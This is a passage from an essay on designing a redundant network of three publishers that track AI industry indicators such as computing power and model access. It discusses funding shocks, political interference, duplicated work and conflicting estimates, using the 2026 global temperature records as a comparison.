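Suppose each of the three publishers has a budget of $2 million and gets 40 percent of it from a different foundation. If the US publisher's foundation leaves, that publisher loses $800,000, or about 13 percent of the network's total budget. It could drop its optional work, use its reserve to pay the staff behind the two indicators it leads, and publish on the usual date. If it still closed, the European publisher would take over the indicator on model access, and either remaining publisher could lead the one on computing power, since both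 already make estimates.

The handover would be harder than it looks in the table. Climate Central told Salon that it had little spare capacity for new projects, and the surviving publishers would have little either. The publishers should decide in advance which series to save first, and set aside enough money to hire one or two of the people who produced them.

But if one foundation paid 40 percent of all three budgets, its departure would cost the network $2.4 million at once, as much as a single monitor with a $6 million budget would lose if it relied on the foundation for the same share. A single monitor with an endowment might withstand that loss better than a badly funded network.

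In the second shock, a government dismisses the head of the institution hosting the third publisher after an unwelcome finding about state contracts. The other two publishers publish on schedule and announce the dismissal beside the latest contract figures. They should not assume that the third publisher's next figures are false, since the US Bureau of Labor Statistics seems to have kept reporting honestly after losing its commissioner. They compare the new edition with their copies of the old data and method, and issue the joint note if they find any unexplained revision.

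If the government closed a source such as the public register of contracts, the network could keep its copies of past figures available and report when and why the series stopped, but it could not produce new ones. Being in another country also does not guarantee a monitor's independence. The White House, for example, asked American developers to keep new models from British testers.

### Duplication, responsibility and conflicting signals

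This design duplicates only the work on computing power and the checks on the other indicators. That still costs money, some of which will look wasted in any year when the estimates agree. A harder problem is that publishers may react to one another. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticises earlier work for treating what agencies do as given, which leaves out competition and collective action problems. Each publisher might investigate less because it expects the others to do it, so three publishers could learn less than one with nobody to rely on.

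Naming a leader for each indicator partly addresses this and the worry about diluted responsibility. If nobody publishes the surveillance figures, the European publisher has failed, and its funders know to ask it why. The checker should collect some evidence of its own before it sees the leader's draft, or the check will become a formality. But no publisher would be responsible for connecting the indicators, for example when a company's campaign donation precedes a police contract, so the three would need to take turns writing a joint yearly summary.

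A drawback of having several monitors is that their signals can conflict, as the temperature records for 2026 show. In September, Rohde expected the year to be the warmest on record (*August 2026 Temperature Update*, 2026). By early November, Hausfather's November update put the chance of this at 97 percent in Berkeley Earth's data but less than 20 percent in the Copernicus data. Copernicus later put the chance of equalling or beating 2024 at about 20 percent (Primorski dnevnik, *Letošnje leto bo verjetno drugo najtoplejše v zgodovini*, 2026). The producers of these records will therefore probably disagree in January 2027 about whether 2026 was the warmest year, and politicians will be able to quote the answer they prefer.

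The records differ less than the odds suggest. All six monthly records rank the first nine months of 2026 as the second warmest, behind 2024, and Hausfather considers it virtually certain that the full year will rank first or second. A few hundredths of a degree decide which. With only one record, the public would hear a confident yes or no on whether 2026 was the warmest year, without learning how close the result was.

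AI monitors could reduce the damage by leading with findings they all support, for example that three companies own more than half of the world's AI computing capacity, and putting close rankings in the notes. A company could still advertise the lowest of three estimates, but a journalist could find the other two, and the reason for the difference, on the same page.
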